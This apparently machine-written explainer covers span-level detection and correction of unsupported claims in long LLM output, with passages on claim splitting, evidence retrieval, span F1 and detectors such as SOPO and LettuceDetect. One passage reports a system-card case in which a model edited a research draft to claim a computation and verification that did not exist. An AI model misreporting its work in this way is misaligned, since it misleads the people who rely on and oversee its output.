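# Correcting unsupported claims in long AI-written text with span-level critiques

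## What it means to correct an unsupported claim

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write reports and summaries thousands of words long. Some statements in those texts have no support in the sources the model worked from. For example, a figure may differ from the one in the source, or a citation may point to a paper that doesn't exist. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes prevention, which changes data and training to make such errors rarer, from mitigation, which improves or trims a text after the model has written it. Span-level correction is a kind of mitigation. Software finds the exact span of words that lacks support, a language model writes a short critique of it, a model edits the text in response, and a final check compares the new version with the old.

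An unsupported claim is a statement that the chosen evidence does not back. The usual word for these errors is the broader term "hallucination", which Lamba and colleagues define as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without a reliable basis. That definition matches how people use the word, but it covers faults that need different tests. Checking whether a statement is true is different from checking whether a particular document backs it, and a correction system can only check statements against the documents it has.

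### Support and truth

In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table with a line for an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which lower is better. Astra scores 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 12.2%. Suppose a model writing a report on AI progress produces this sentence:

> GPT-6 Astra hallucinates in 2% of its answers, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

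The text is the whole report. The evidence is whatever someone chooses to check the text against, here the announcement. An atomic claim is a short sentence stating one fact, extracted from the text so that a checker can judge it on its own. The example contains at least three atomic claims: Astra's rate is 2%, Sol's rate is 12.2%, and the rates are shares of the models' answers. A span is a continuous run of characters in the text, from a single word to a sentence. The span that makes the claim about Astra unsupported is "2%".

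A claim is supported if a reader who had only the evidence, and trusted it, would accept the claim, as with Sol's 12.2%. It is contradicted if that reader would reject it, as with Astra's 2%. It is absent if the evidence doesn't settle it either way. "Of its answers" is absent because the table gives a percentage but not what it is a percentage of. Contradicted and absent claims are both unsupported, but they need different repairs. An editor can fix a contradicted claim by copying the right value from the evidence, but has to cut an absent claim, weaken it or look for more evidence.

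A claim is false if it doesn't match the world, which is a separate question from whether the evidence supports or contradicts it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked the announcement through archived copies. The early copies gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m. on launch day gave 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening OpenAI had restored the original numbers. If the restored numbers are right and the correction system is given the 5:20 copy as its evidence, the claim about Astra is supported but false, and the claim about Sol is contradicted but true. A system that worked flawlessly from that copy would leave the incorrect 2% in place and change the correct 12.2% to 9.4%.

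Probably more often, the claim is true but the evidence doesn't mention it. For example, the model may add a correct date from memory that none of the retrieved documents contain.

To apply these definitions, somebody has to decide how much inference the imaginary reader may do. "Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's" appears nowhere in the announcement, but it follows by division, and most people would count it as supported. "Astra is three times as trustworthy" does not follow. Somebody also has to decide how to treat conflicting evidence. If the evidence includes both archived copies, one supports the 2% and the other contradicts it, so the claim has no definite status without a rule such as preferring the latest version.

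### The four stages and the two conditions of success

Correction has four stages: detect, critique, rewrite and check. The detector takes the text and the evidence and returns the spans that lack support, which in the example are "2%" and "of its answers". The critic takes each span, with the surrounding text and the evidence, and returns a critique containing the span, a suggested replacement and the reason. For "2%", the replacement is "4.2%" because the announcement's table lists that figure. The rewriting model takes the text and the critiques and returns a revised text. The check uses both versions and the evidence to keep or reject the revision. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) uses the same first three stages in its Detect, Critique, Refine method.

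A language model does the rewrite because an ordinary program that pasted each replacement over its span could break the sentence. In the example, a sensible replacement for "of its answers" is "on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark", but pasting it in gives the ungrammatical "GPT-6 Astra hallucinates in 4.2% on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark". A rewriting model can turn this into "GPT-6 Astra scores 4.2% on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol". But a model with enough freedom to fix the grammar can also make changes that nobody asked for.

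A correction has to meet two conditions. The evidence must support a larger share of the claims in the revised text than in the original, and the revision must keep the original's style, structure and any content that was already sound. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. Deleting everything except one well-sourced sentence brings support to 100%, and returning the text unchanged preserves all of it. Evaluations therefore need to measure both retention and factual precision.

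The same tension exists before correction, in how readily a model answers questions. Anthropic found that on factual questions answered from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A correction system that deletes every uncertain claim makes the opposite trade-off, removing some true statements along with the false ones.

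### Revising or starting again

Revising a flawed draft can leave fewer errors and less to recheck than replacing it with a new one. Suppose a model gets 2% of its claims wrong and writes a report with 200 atomic claims, about four of which are wrong. A new draft from the same model and evidence would also contain about four errors, possibly in new places, and someone would have to check all 200 claims again. If the detector instead finds three of the four errors in the original draft and the edits are sound, one error remains and the 196 correct claims are unchanged. There is even more reason to leave parts of the text alone when people have already read, approved or hand-edited them.

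Regenerating the text doesn't reliably remove the old errors, either. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations in which models must cite sources inline, counted how many wrong references from a model's first answer reappeared in later turns. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%) and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%). *HalluHard* takes this as support for the hypothesis that models condition on their own earlier mistakes, but the counts don't rule out a simpler explanation, that a model recalls the same wrong reference twice. If conditioning is the cause, it would be better to regenerate in a new conversation, without the flawed draft. The rewriting model can't avoid seeing the draft, since it has to edit it.

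Regenerating a draft is better than correcting it when the errors come from the conditions under which the model wrote it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models with trap questions about entities that did not exist. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of these questions with 32,000 tokens of context (tokens are the word fragments that models read) and almost 70% with 200,000 tokens. Both figures are its best results across all settings tested. A draft written with the longer context is probably not worth repairing span by span, and starting over with less text should help more.

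OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of fault in the work behind a text. GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to state that an equation was backed by a computation and a verification. Neither existed, because the script only assigned the known target value. An editor could make the draft honest by deleting the word "verified", but it would still lack the computation.

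A text's argument can also depend on an unsupported claim. If the imaginary report on AI progress concludes that hallucination fell sixfold in one generation, that conclusion no longer follows once 2% is changed to 4.2%, and a heading and several transitions that depend on it may need to change too. When enough sentences depend on the claim, patching the text takes more work than rewriting it, and deciding when that is the case requires judgement. The decision to rewrite is easier for very short answers, because there is little in them to preserve.

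### How often current models make unsupported claims

Published error rates depend heavily on what the test counts. OpenAI's 2026 system cards, the safety and testing documents it publishes with each model, use ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer than Sol, with the clearest gains at low reasoning settings. The conversations are hard cases by design, and OpenAI warns against reading their error rates as rates in ordinary use. OpenAI also ran a test closer to ordinary use, in which it re-ran past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. It described the rate of fabricated facts as "very low" but acknowledged that the judge model for that category has lower precision.

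The most recent percentages for long answers are from 2025. OpenAI ran two tests of long-form writing, LongFact and FActScore, for the GPT-5 launch. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes FActScore as splitting a text into atomic claims and checking each against a knowledge source, usually on narrow tasks such as biographies. The news site Aigazine later reported figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, for which an AI grader with web access had checked answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. The table lists these figures with those from 2026.

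| Test | What it counts | Models | Rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact and FActScore, browsing on | Average hallucination rate | Five OpenAI models, 2025 | 0.6% to 5.7% | OpenAI |
| LongFact and FActScore, browsing off | Average hallucination rate | Seven OpenAI models, 2025 | 0.8% to 37.7% | OpenAI |
| Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | Incorrect claims | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | Aigazine |
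| Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | Responses with a major error | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 5.8% | Aigazine |
| Internal hallucination benchmark | Not stated | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.2%; 12.2% | OpenAI |
| Trap questions, 32,000 tokens | Invented answers | Best of 35 models, 2026 | 1.2% | *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* |
| Trap questions, 200,000 tokens | Invented answers | Best model at that length, 2026 | 10.3% | *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* |

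The 4.2% is the most recent laboratory figure but the least useful one here. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of the test, not even the number of items. The figure appears in the announcement's alignment table. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI writes that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, which roughly matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. So the benchmark may well measure false claims about what the model can do, and have little to do with errors in a long report.

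The trap questions don't test long answers either, but they do isolate one failure, which is answering when the evidence doesn't contain the answer. Models are worse at this than the best scores suggest. At 32,000 tokens, only 7 of the 35 models invented answers to fewer than 10% of the questions, and 17 did so for more than 25%.

Browsing appears to help a great deal on LongFact and FActScore, though the chart without browsing includes two extra models, which may explain part of the gap. These tests also differ from the task of correction. A grader that can search the web marks a claim wrong when it looks false. A detector that checks a report against a fixed set of documents will also flag true claims that the documents don't contain, so it should find more unsupported claims in the same text than the table would suggest.

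The two GPT-5.2 rows show that a small error rate per claim produces a larger one per answer, and the effect grows with length. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a report with 100 atomic claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Errors probably cluster, so fewer reports would contain any, but those that do would tend to contain several.

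## Splitting the text into claims and gathering evidence

Before a detector can check a text, software has to split it into units small enough to verify, then find evidence for each one. Afterwards, it has to match each verdict to the words it concerns. Errors in these steps are hard to tell from errors in the text. If the splitting step garbles a correct statement, the detector flags it, and the rewriting model may then replace it with something false.

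### Sentences and atomic claims

Judging a whole answer at once works badly because the surrounding correct content obscures an isolated error, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues. The simplest smaller unit to check is the sentence. Many pipelines go further and have a language model extract the atomic claims from each sentence.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) tells the model that splits the text into claims to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", since dropping them can change what a claim means. The model doesn't see the evidence, so the evidence can't influence how it words the claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* is stricter and has the model copy claims word for word, because a paraphrase may fix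 an error that the verifier should find.

This sentence, adapted from an example by Liu, Thoma and Rettinger in *TriQua* (2026), shows what each choice gains and loses:

> France is in Europe and, as of 2026, has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments.

| Split | Units that the verifier judges |
| --- | --- |
| By sentence | The sentence as written |
| By atomic claim | (1) France is in Europe. (2) France has a population of 64.5 million. (3) The 64.5 million figure is for 2026. (4) The 64.5 million figure excludes overseas departments. |
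| By claim with qualifiers | (1) France is in Europe. (2) France has a population of 64.5 million [year: 2026] [excludes: overseas departments]. |

Suppose the evidence gives 64.5 million as the figure for 2025. A verifier that judges the whole sentence can only mark all of it unsupported, including the part about Europe. With atomic claims, only the claim about the year fails, so the critic can locate the error. But the atomic claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits the original sentence's conditions. If the evidence also gives a larger total that includes the overseas departments, the verifier may reject this claim even when the original sentence was right. Attaching the conditions as qualifiers avoids the problem, and Liu and colleagues have the verifier identify the component that fails. They acknowledge that checking every component is stricter and can produce more false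 flags.

Splitting text into finer claims doesn't reliably make verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed changes for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues got a similar result with much newer models on short claims that came with their evidence. With one Qwen3.5 model, judging each claim whole scored 87.6% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false flags, while their own splitting method scored 83.5%. With a larger Qwen3.5 model, the gap was only 0.3 points. Most of the loss came from rejecting supported claims, because the whole claim fails if any component does.

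Splitting text into too few claims can also make verification less accurate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared splitters across six tests. One that produced about 23 claims per input scored 65.5%, one that produced fewer than two scored 65.9%, and the paper's own, which produced about eight, scored 71.8%. The splitters differed in other ways too, so the number of claims may not explain all of the gap. But on long answers from Microsoft Copilot, the verifier caught only 8% of the unsupported answers when it used the coarsest splitter. Magomere and colleagues think this is because a search based on a broad mixture of facts is less likely to find evidence against any one of them. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) had already found that verifiers don't perform best on the finest claims.

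All of these tests check only whether a claim or an answer is supported. A correction system also has to identify which words are wrong, so splitting can be useful even where it doesn't improve accuracy. The system could save money by judging whole sentences first and splitting only the ones that fail, but it might miss an error buried in a long sentence.

*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the number of claims also affects the factual precision score. A text with one unsupported claim has a precision of 87.5% if the splitter divides it into eight claims and about 96% if it divides it into 23. Comparing a text before and after correction is only fair if the same splitter handles both versions.

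### Making each claim readable alone

A verifier can't check "It rose to 12% the following year" without knowing what rose, and after which year. Magomere and colleagues handle this in four steps within a single model call. The model first decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable. It then rewrites the sentence to stand alone, using only the user's question and the two sentences on either side. Next, it notes relationships such as cause, comparison and attribution, so that they aren't lost when the sentence is split. Finally, it extracts the claims.

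*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a splitter with stricter limits on guessing. It expands a partial name or an acronym only if the full form appears in the question or the surrounding text, since a wrong guess would add an error that wasn't in the text. It usually puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace". If it can't resolve a sentence's meaning, it drops the whole sentence. That is reasonable for measuring a model's accuracy, but in a correction system the sentence goes unchecked.

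A claim can read well on its own and still lack context it needs. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a splitter takes a sentence about John Smith supporting government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles and extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations". A search then finds Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the verifier rejects the claim solely because of the bad split, even though the original sentence was correct.

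To measure how often this happens, Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-4o restore the missing context to each claim, searched the web separately for both versions and compared the verdicts. Across four splitters and two search set-ups, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. Between 4.4% and 5.9% of claims were unsupported alone but supported with their context, which makes them false flags. Another 6.5% to 8.2% were supported alone but unsupported with their context, so the split may have hidden an error.

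These rates are high compared with the error rates of current models. In a report with 200 atomic claims, four of them wrong, 4.4% to 5.9% would mean about 9 to 12 false flags. The true number is probably lower, because the two searches could return different pages for reasons unrelated to the missing context. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Splitters misstate the text outright less often, at least with good methods. Metropolitansky and Larson found that 89.1% to 99.2% of extracted claims followed from the text, depending on the splitter. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims from 15 responses, in which one claim misstated the response, 13 couldn't be understood on their own and three were missing. All three splitters that Liu and colleagues tested were over 99% faithful on biographies, according to two AI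 judges. On harder material, the one that used strict subject-relation-object triples fell to between 91% and 93%, while the one that added qualifiers stayed above 98%.

Splitters also miss checkable information. Metropolitansky and Larson broke sentences into individual pieces of information and found that Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the checkable pieces, while those of VeriScore, a more selective splitter, covered 56.1%. A passage may therefore have no flags because the splitter skipped it.

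### Choosing the evidence

The evidence can come from a document the user supplies, passages retrieved for each claim from a fixed collection, or a web search. A supplied document suits checking a summary, which should contain only information from its source. Retrieval suits a collection too large for the verifier to read in full each time. Web search suits a report with no fixed set of sources, but the evidence can change between runs.

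A search query can come from the user's question or from the claims in the answer. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) tried both for a competition in which systems had to mark the unsupported spans in short answers. On the English test, their simplest system scored 0.44 without evidence, 0.56 with evidence from the question and 0.55 with evidence from the claims. Having evidence mattered far more than how they searched for it. In a long report, though, many claims are only loosely connected to the original question, so searching by claim should matter more.

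Each claim also seems to need its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims. Splitting improved the verdicts on the rumours when people had picked out the evidence for each smaller claim. When the model was given all the rumour's evidence, repeated after every smaller claim, splitting didn't help and often made verdicts worse. The best results relied on correct human verdicts for the smaller claims, so they are an upper limit on what an automatic system could do.

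A claim may be marked "absent" only because the search missed the passage that supports it. Metropolitansky and Larson, for example, counted a claim as unsupported if the search returned nothing. One remedy is to check flagged claims again against more material. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which compares AI-written papers with the originals, sends only the flagged claims to an agent that can read the original paper's source files, code, figures and tables. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* compares each claim first with separate chunks of the evidence and then with all of it, which also helps when the support for one claim is spread across several places.

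Sources can disagree even when retrieval is good. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, compared four retrieval designs and examined all 606 flags by hand. In 50 cases, the claim was correct according to an outside source, and the guidelines didn't directly contradict it. In another 37, the claim followed a different version of a guideline. A system can rank its sources in advance or represent the conflict explicitly, as FactReasoner does with a graph of claims and evidence. If it does neither, the verdict may depend on which passage the search returned first.

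How recent the evidence should be depends on the purpose of the check. Akhter and colleagues allowed only articles from within about two days of each event, because later reporting would reveal facts that nobody had when the rumour spread. That rule is right for judging whether a writer had grounds for a claim at the time, but someone correcting a report for publication today would usually want the newest source. If the only source is older than the text, it helps to keep the date in the claim. A verifier given a claim "as of 2026" and a figure for 2024 can answer that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, but without the date the claim would look contradicted.

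### Two verdicts or three

The simplest scheme, which Magomere and colleagues use, has two verdicts, supported and not supported. Factual precision requires only these two. A three-way scheme separates claims the evidence contradicts, often labelled "refuted", from those the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, labelled "unverifiable", "unknown" or "neutral". The third verdict helps with correction because these two kinds of unsupported claim need different repairs.

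The third verdict also lets the verifier abstain when it is unsure. Akhter and colleagues found that when verdicts on the parts of a claim were unreliable, abstaining harmed the overall verdict much less than confident wrong answers did.

How the system handles unverifiable claims makes a big difference. Masimov and colleagues tested a pipeline that rewrites only refuted claims and leaves unverifiable ones in place. It automatically treats facts about an individual patient as unverifiable, which makes sense because no general guideline could contain them. In a research report, rewriting only refuted claims would leave most of the unsupported claims in place. In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent search the web for evidence on the statements in 900 reports from nine commercial research systems. The agent labelled more statements "unknown" than "wrong" for every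 system, and about two and a half times as many overall. Four experts agreed with the agent on 73% of a sample of 80 statements, but that comparison counted "wrong" and "unknown" as the same verdict, so it doesn't show how well the agent can tell them apart.

Some claims are hard to judge under either scheme. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) lists several sources of ambiguity, such as a claim that gives a person's full name when the document gives only part of it, or a claim of 1,000 when the document says 1,001. The rule on how much inference to allow should therefore also cover rounding and background knowledge, because otherwise the same claim may be marked supported in one paragraph and unsupported in another.

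### From verdicts back to words

A verdict applies to a claim, but the rewriting model needs the span of text to change. Rewording a claim so that it makes sense on its own makes this span harder to find, because the claim no longer appears verbatim in the text. Storing the original sentence with each claim helps by limiting the search to that sentence.

Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) tried three ways of finding the span, each with a different detection method. The scores below measure how much the spans they found overlap with those that human annotators marked. Each score is the number of characters in both sets of spans divided by the number in at least one.

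| How the system detects errors | How it finds the span | Score, evidence from question | Score, evidence from claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model quotes the unsupported text | Exact substring match | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| A model checks facts against a knowledge graph | A model maps false facts to spans | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| A model corrects the answer with as few changes as possible | Edit distance between the two versions | 0.53 | 0.53 |

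Exact matching takes little compute, but it fails if the model misquotes the text, and a short quotation can match in more than one place. For example, in the sentence "GPT-6 Astra hallucinates in 2% of its answers, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol", a search for "2%" also finds the end of "12.2%", a correct figure. Asking the model to quote a few neighbouring words would prevent this.

Edit distance finds the smallest set of word changes that turns the original into the corrected version, and the system marks every word that was deleted or replaced. This gives a suggested replacement along with each marked span. But needless rephrasing also counts as an error, and if the original is missing a word, there is nothing to mark. The method was the most expensive of the three because it used the reasoning model o1.

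Mapping false facts to spans did much worse. The detection methods also differed, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the mapping caused the gap. But when Huang and colleagues inspected the output, they found that the knowledge graph identified false facts reasonably well and that the mapping was "extremely unreliable".

People also disagree about where an unsupported span begins and ends. When members of the team marked a set of English answers themselves, their average overlap with the official spans was 0.43, while the team's best system scored 0.57 on the same answers. So a score near 0.56 doesn't mean the system missed half of the errors. For correction, the exact boundary matters less than whether the span contains the error, because the rewriting model also receives the rest of the sentence.

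### Aligning the output with the input

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, link each word of the output to a word in the input instead of splitting the output into claims. Their method hides one output word at a time and uses a small language model to find the input word that best fits the gap. If even the best match scores below a threshold, the method marks the hidden word as unsupported. Whether or not a word is marked, its best match shows a person or a critic where to look in the input. The method is slow on long texts because the model has to process the input again for every word.

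The links lead to the right sentence more reliably than to the right word. One author rated 588 supported words by hand. The top match was the exact evidence for 188 of them, and for another 267 it was in the right sentence or a relevant one.

The method detects invented content much better than contradictions. It caught 76% of the characters in obvious inventions and 83% in subtle ones, but only 16% in obvious contradictions and 18% in subtle ones. A word that contradicts the input usually has a close counterpart there, so it scores well. In one example, the output states that a pharmacists' association "urged" certain laws, when the input states that it opposes them. The method linked the two words correctly but still labeled "urged" as supported.

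Unfortunately, contradictions are also the easiest errors to repair. It might work better to find the span with another detector and use the alignment only to find the passage the critic needs. The hand ratings barely test this use, since they include only nine contradicted words that the method had flagged. For five of those, the top match was useful evidence.

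## Finding the unsupported spans

Detectors range from small classifiers that label every word to large language models that reason about the text and quote the unsupported parts. Most comparisons rank them by span F1, which is easy to misread.

### Span precision, recall and F1

Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, treat a span as a set of character positions. They compare the positions that the detector marked with those that human annotators marked:

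- Precision = characters that both marked ÷ characters that the detector marked
- Recall = characters that both marked ÷ characters that the annotators marked
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a report contains the sentence "GPT-6 Astra scores 2% on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark." The announcement gives 4.2%, so the annotators mark only the two characters "2%".

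| What the detector marks | Characters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "2%" | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "scores 2%" | 9 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| The whole sentence | 67 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Including one harmless word costs almost two-thirds of the score, although an editor would find the error just as easily. The shorter the error, the harsher the penalty. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, print a real case, a summary of a passage about the University of Mississippi. GPT-5-mini covered everything the annotators had marked in it, but two-thirds of what it marked lay outside their spans. It scored 0.33 for precision, 1.00 for recall and 0.50 for F1. (Huang and Lane count tokens instead of characters, but the arithmetic is the same.)

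The method of averaging matters even more. Dong and colleagues pool the characters from all the texts and calculate one F1. Huang and Lane score each text separately and take the mean, so a text with no errors scores 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. On one set of questions, LettuceDetect-large scores 0.644 when the characters are pooled and 0.833 when the scores are averaged by text.

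When most of the texts have no errors, averaging scores by text gives a high score to a detector that marks nothing. Dong and colleagues mention a version of this question set with 875 answers, apparently 160 with errors and 715 without. Huang and Lane's version also has 875 answers. If the split is the same, a detector that marked nothing would score about 0.82 on their per-text average and zero on the pooled measure.

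### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors, such as MiniCheck and AlignScore, estimate whether the evidence supports a single sentence. MiniCheck creates some of its unsupported training examples by pairing a document with a claim that summarises it, then removing sentences from the document. AlignScore splits the evidence into chunks, scores the sentence against each chunk and combines the scores. Both detectors mark whole sentences, so the critic still has to work out which words are wrong.

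A token classifier is more precise. *LettuceDetect* (2025) describes a model that reads the evidence, question and answer as one sequence and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. Neighbouring unsupported tokens form a span. The model is trained on texts in which people have marked the unsupported spans.

Such texts are scarce. LettuceDetect was trained on the data set from *RAGTruth* (2024), which contains about 18,000 annotated answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. In one answer, the annotators marked only the words "highest 75%", where the source has "lowest 75% or highest 25%". *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public data set of answers from retrieved passages with human labels fine enough to test a detector token by token. *CORTEX* also used a second data set, which had only sentence labels,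 and counted every token in a bad sentence as bad. Training on labels like that probably makes a detector mark spans that are too wide.

A third kind of detector is a language model trained to write out the unsupported words. The RAGTruth detector, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, receives the evidence and the text and outputs the unsupported strings. A program then has to find each string in the text, which can cause the same matching problems as any other quotation. FAVA, a related detector, copies out the whole text with markers around the unsupported parts.

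In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of detector as successors to LettuceDetect. Because labels were scarce, they created most of the errors themselves. They had a language model propose a small replacement that would make a correct answer wrong, then used a program to apply it, so they knew exactly where the error was. Their training set has about 145,000 examples, covering code, software tool output, structured documents and ordinary prose.

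One successor is a 307-million-parameter token classifier built on the mmBERT model. The other is a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that writes out each unsupported span with a category, such as "contradiction" or "fabricated reference". The Qwen model did better on every type of material, with an overall span F1 of 0.689 against 0.642, but it takes more compute to run. It can process 32,768 tokens at once, whereas the mmBERT classifier was trained on at most 8,192.

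The new models cover more kinds of text than the original LettuceDetect, but they don't seem to find unsupported spans in ordinary prose any better. On RAGTruth, where people marked the errors, the Qwen model scores 0.574, while Dong and colleagues list the original LettuceDetect-large at 0.589. The Qwen model's best scores, 0.866 on software documentation and 0.817 on Wikipedia, are on tests whose errors came from the same process as those in its training data, so it may partly have learned to recognise that process.

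A general language model can also detect spans without special training. Huang and Lane give the model the question, the evidence and the answer, and ask it to list the incorrect spans, each as short as possible. If the answer is fully correct, the list should be empty. The prompt includes a few short examples, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", for which the right output is "Berlin" alone.

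### Training a detector by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the attempts that earn a higher reward. Dong and colleagues point out several problems with using span F1, an obvious choice, directly as the reward for a detector. On a hard text, every attempt may score zero, so the model has nothing to learn from. In a short span, one misplaced token can cut the reward from 1.0 to 0.2. The model's reasoning also tends to get longer without getting better.

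Their method, Socratic Guided Policy Optimization (SOPO), adds a frozen 80-billion-parameter model as a teacher for the student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The teacher sees the correct spans but has instructions not to reveal them. When the student scores below 0.6, the teacher may point to the first faulty step in the student's reasoning and ask a leading question. The student then tries again, for up to six attempts in total.

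The reward is the average F1 of the attempts, reduced by 20% for each attempt after the first. Two attempts that average 0.65 therefore earn 0.52, while a single attempt at 0.65 earns 0.65. This encourages the student to find the right spans without help, because after training it has no help and only one attempt.

These are the pooled results on RAGTruth's 2,700 test texts:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
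| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOPO, 4 billion parameters | 0.673 | 0.598 | 0.633 |
| Same student, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.664 | 0.551 | 0.602 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.649 | 0.540 | 0.589 |
| o3, prompted | 0.438 | 0.632 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.328 | 0.677 | 0.442 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.307 | 0.711 | 0.429 |

Over ten runs, SOPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 3.9 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.6. The interval doesn't include random variation between training runs, because Dong and colleagues didn't repeat the training. The teacher's question seems to help more than its analysis, since the student scored 0.623 with only the question and 0.595 with only the analysis. Letting the teacher reveal facts from the answer raised the reward early in training but lowered the test score to 0.617.

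GPT-5 covers more of the annotators' spans than SOPO does, but more than two-thirds of what it marks lies outside them. Some of that extra text will come from spans that are too wide, some will come from false flags, and some may be real errors that the annotators missed. The score doesn't distinguish between these. SOPO's student also learned from RAGTruth's annotations, so it could learn the annotators' habits, while GPT-5 had only a prompt to infer them from.

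Dong and colleagues also tested SOPO on four other data sets, and it scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on all of them. They didn't run the prompted models on those sets, so it isn't clear whether SOPO would still beat them on unfamiliar material. On RAGTruth, the most persistent hard cases were often texts with exactly one unsupported span, because the model kept marking supported content too. SOPO averaged 0.584 on those. That is a concern for correcting the output of current models, which make few errors.

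### Seven detectors on six tasks

SHAM-Bench tests whether a detector works on texts unlike the ones it was trained on. Huang and Lane combined six data sets with human-marked spans into 6,461 examples covering six tasks, and ran seven detectors on them. One was PsiloQA, a token classifier trained on answers that GPT-4o annotated. The table gives span F1, and the overall score is the mean across the six tasks. MiniCheck and AlignScore mark only whole sentences, so they have only a sentence-level score, which counts a sentence as marked if any part of it is marked.

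| Detector | Open questions | Questions with context | Data to text | Biographies | Summaries | Translation | Overall | Sentence-level overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGTruth | 0.367 | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.354 | 0.469 | 0.398 | 0.518 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.402 | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.498 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.324 | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.198 | 0.541 | 0.382 | 0.482 | 0.638 |
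| FAVA | 0.319 | 0.696 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.411 | 0.381 | 0.540 |
| PsiloQA | 0.338 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.216 | 0.239 | 0.484 |
| MiniCheck | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.632 |
| AlignScore | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.595 |

The RAGTruth detector has the highest overall score, but only because of its results on the tasks it trained on. It scores 0.865 on questions with context, which come from its own data set, and 0.367 on open questions from outside it. Prompted GPT-5-mini is close behind overall at 0.498 and varies least across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07 against the detector's 0.19. It also has the best sentence-level score, which may matter more for correction than finding exact span boundaries.

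The 0.865 is less impressive given that a detector could score about 0.82 by marking nothing. Familiar data still gives a real advantage. Dong and colleagues report pooled scores for the same type of question, where marking nothing scores zero. On that measure, LettuceDetect-large scores 0.644 and GPT-5-mini scores 0.472.

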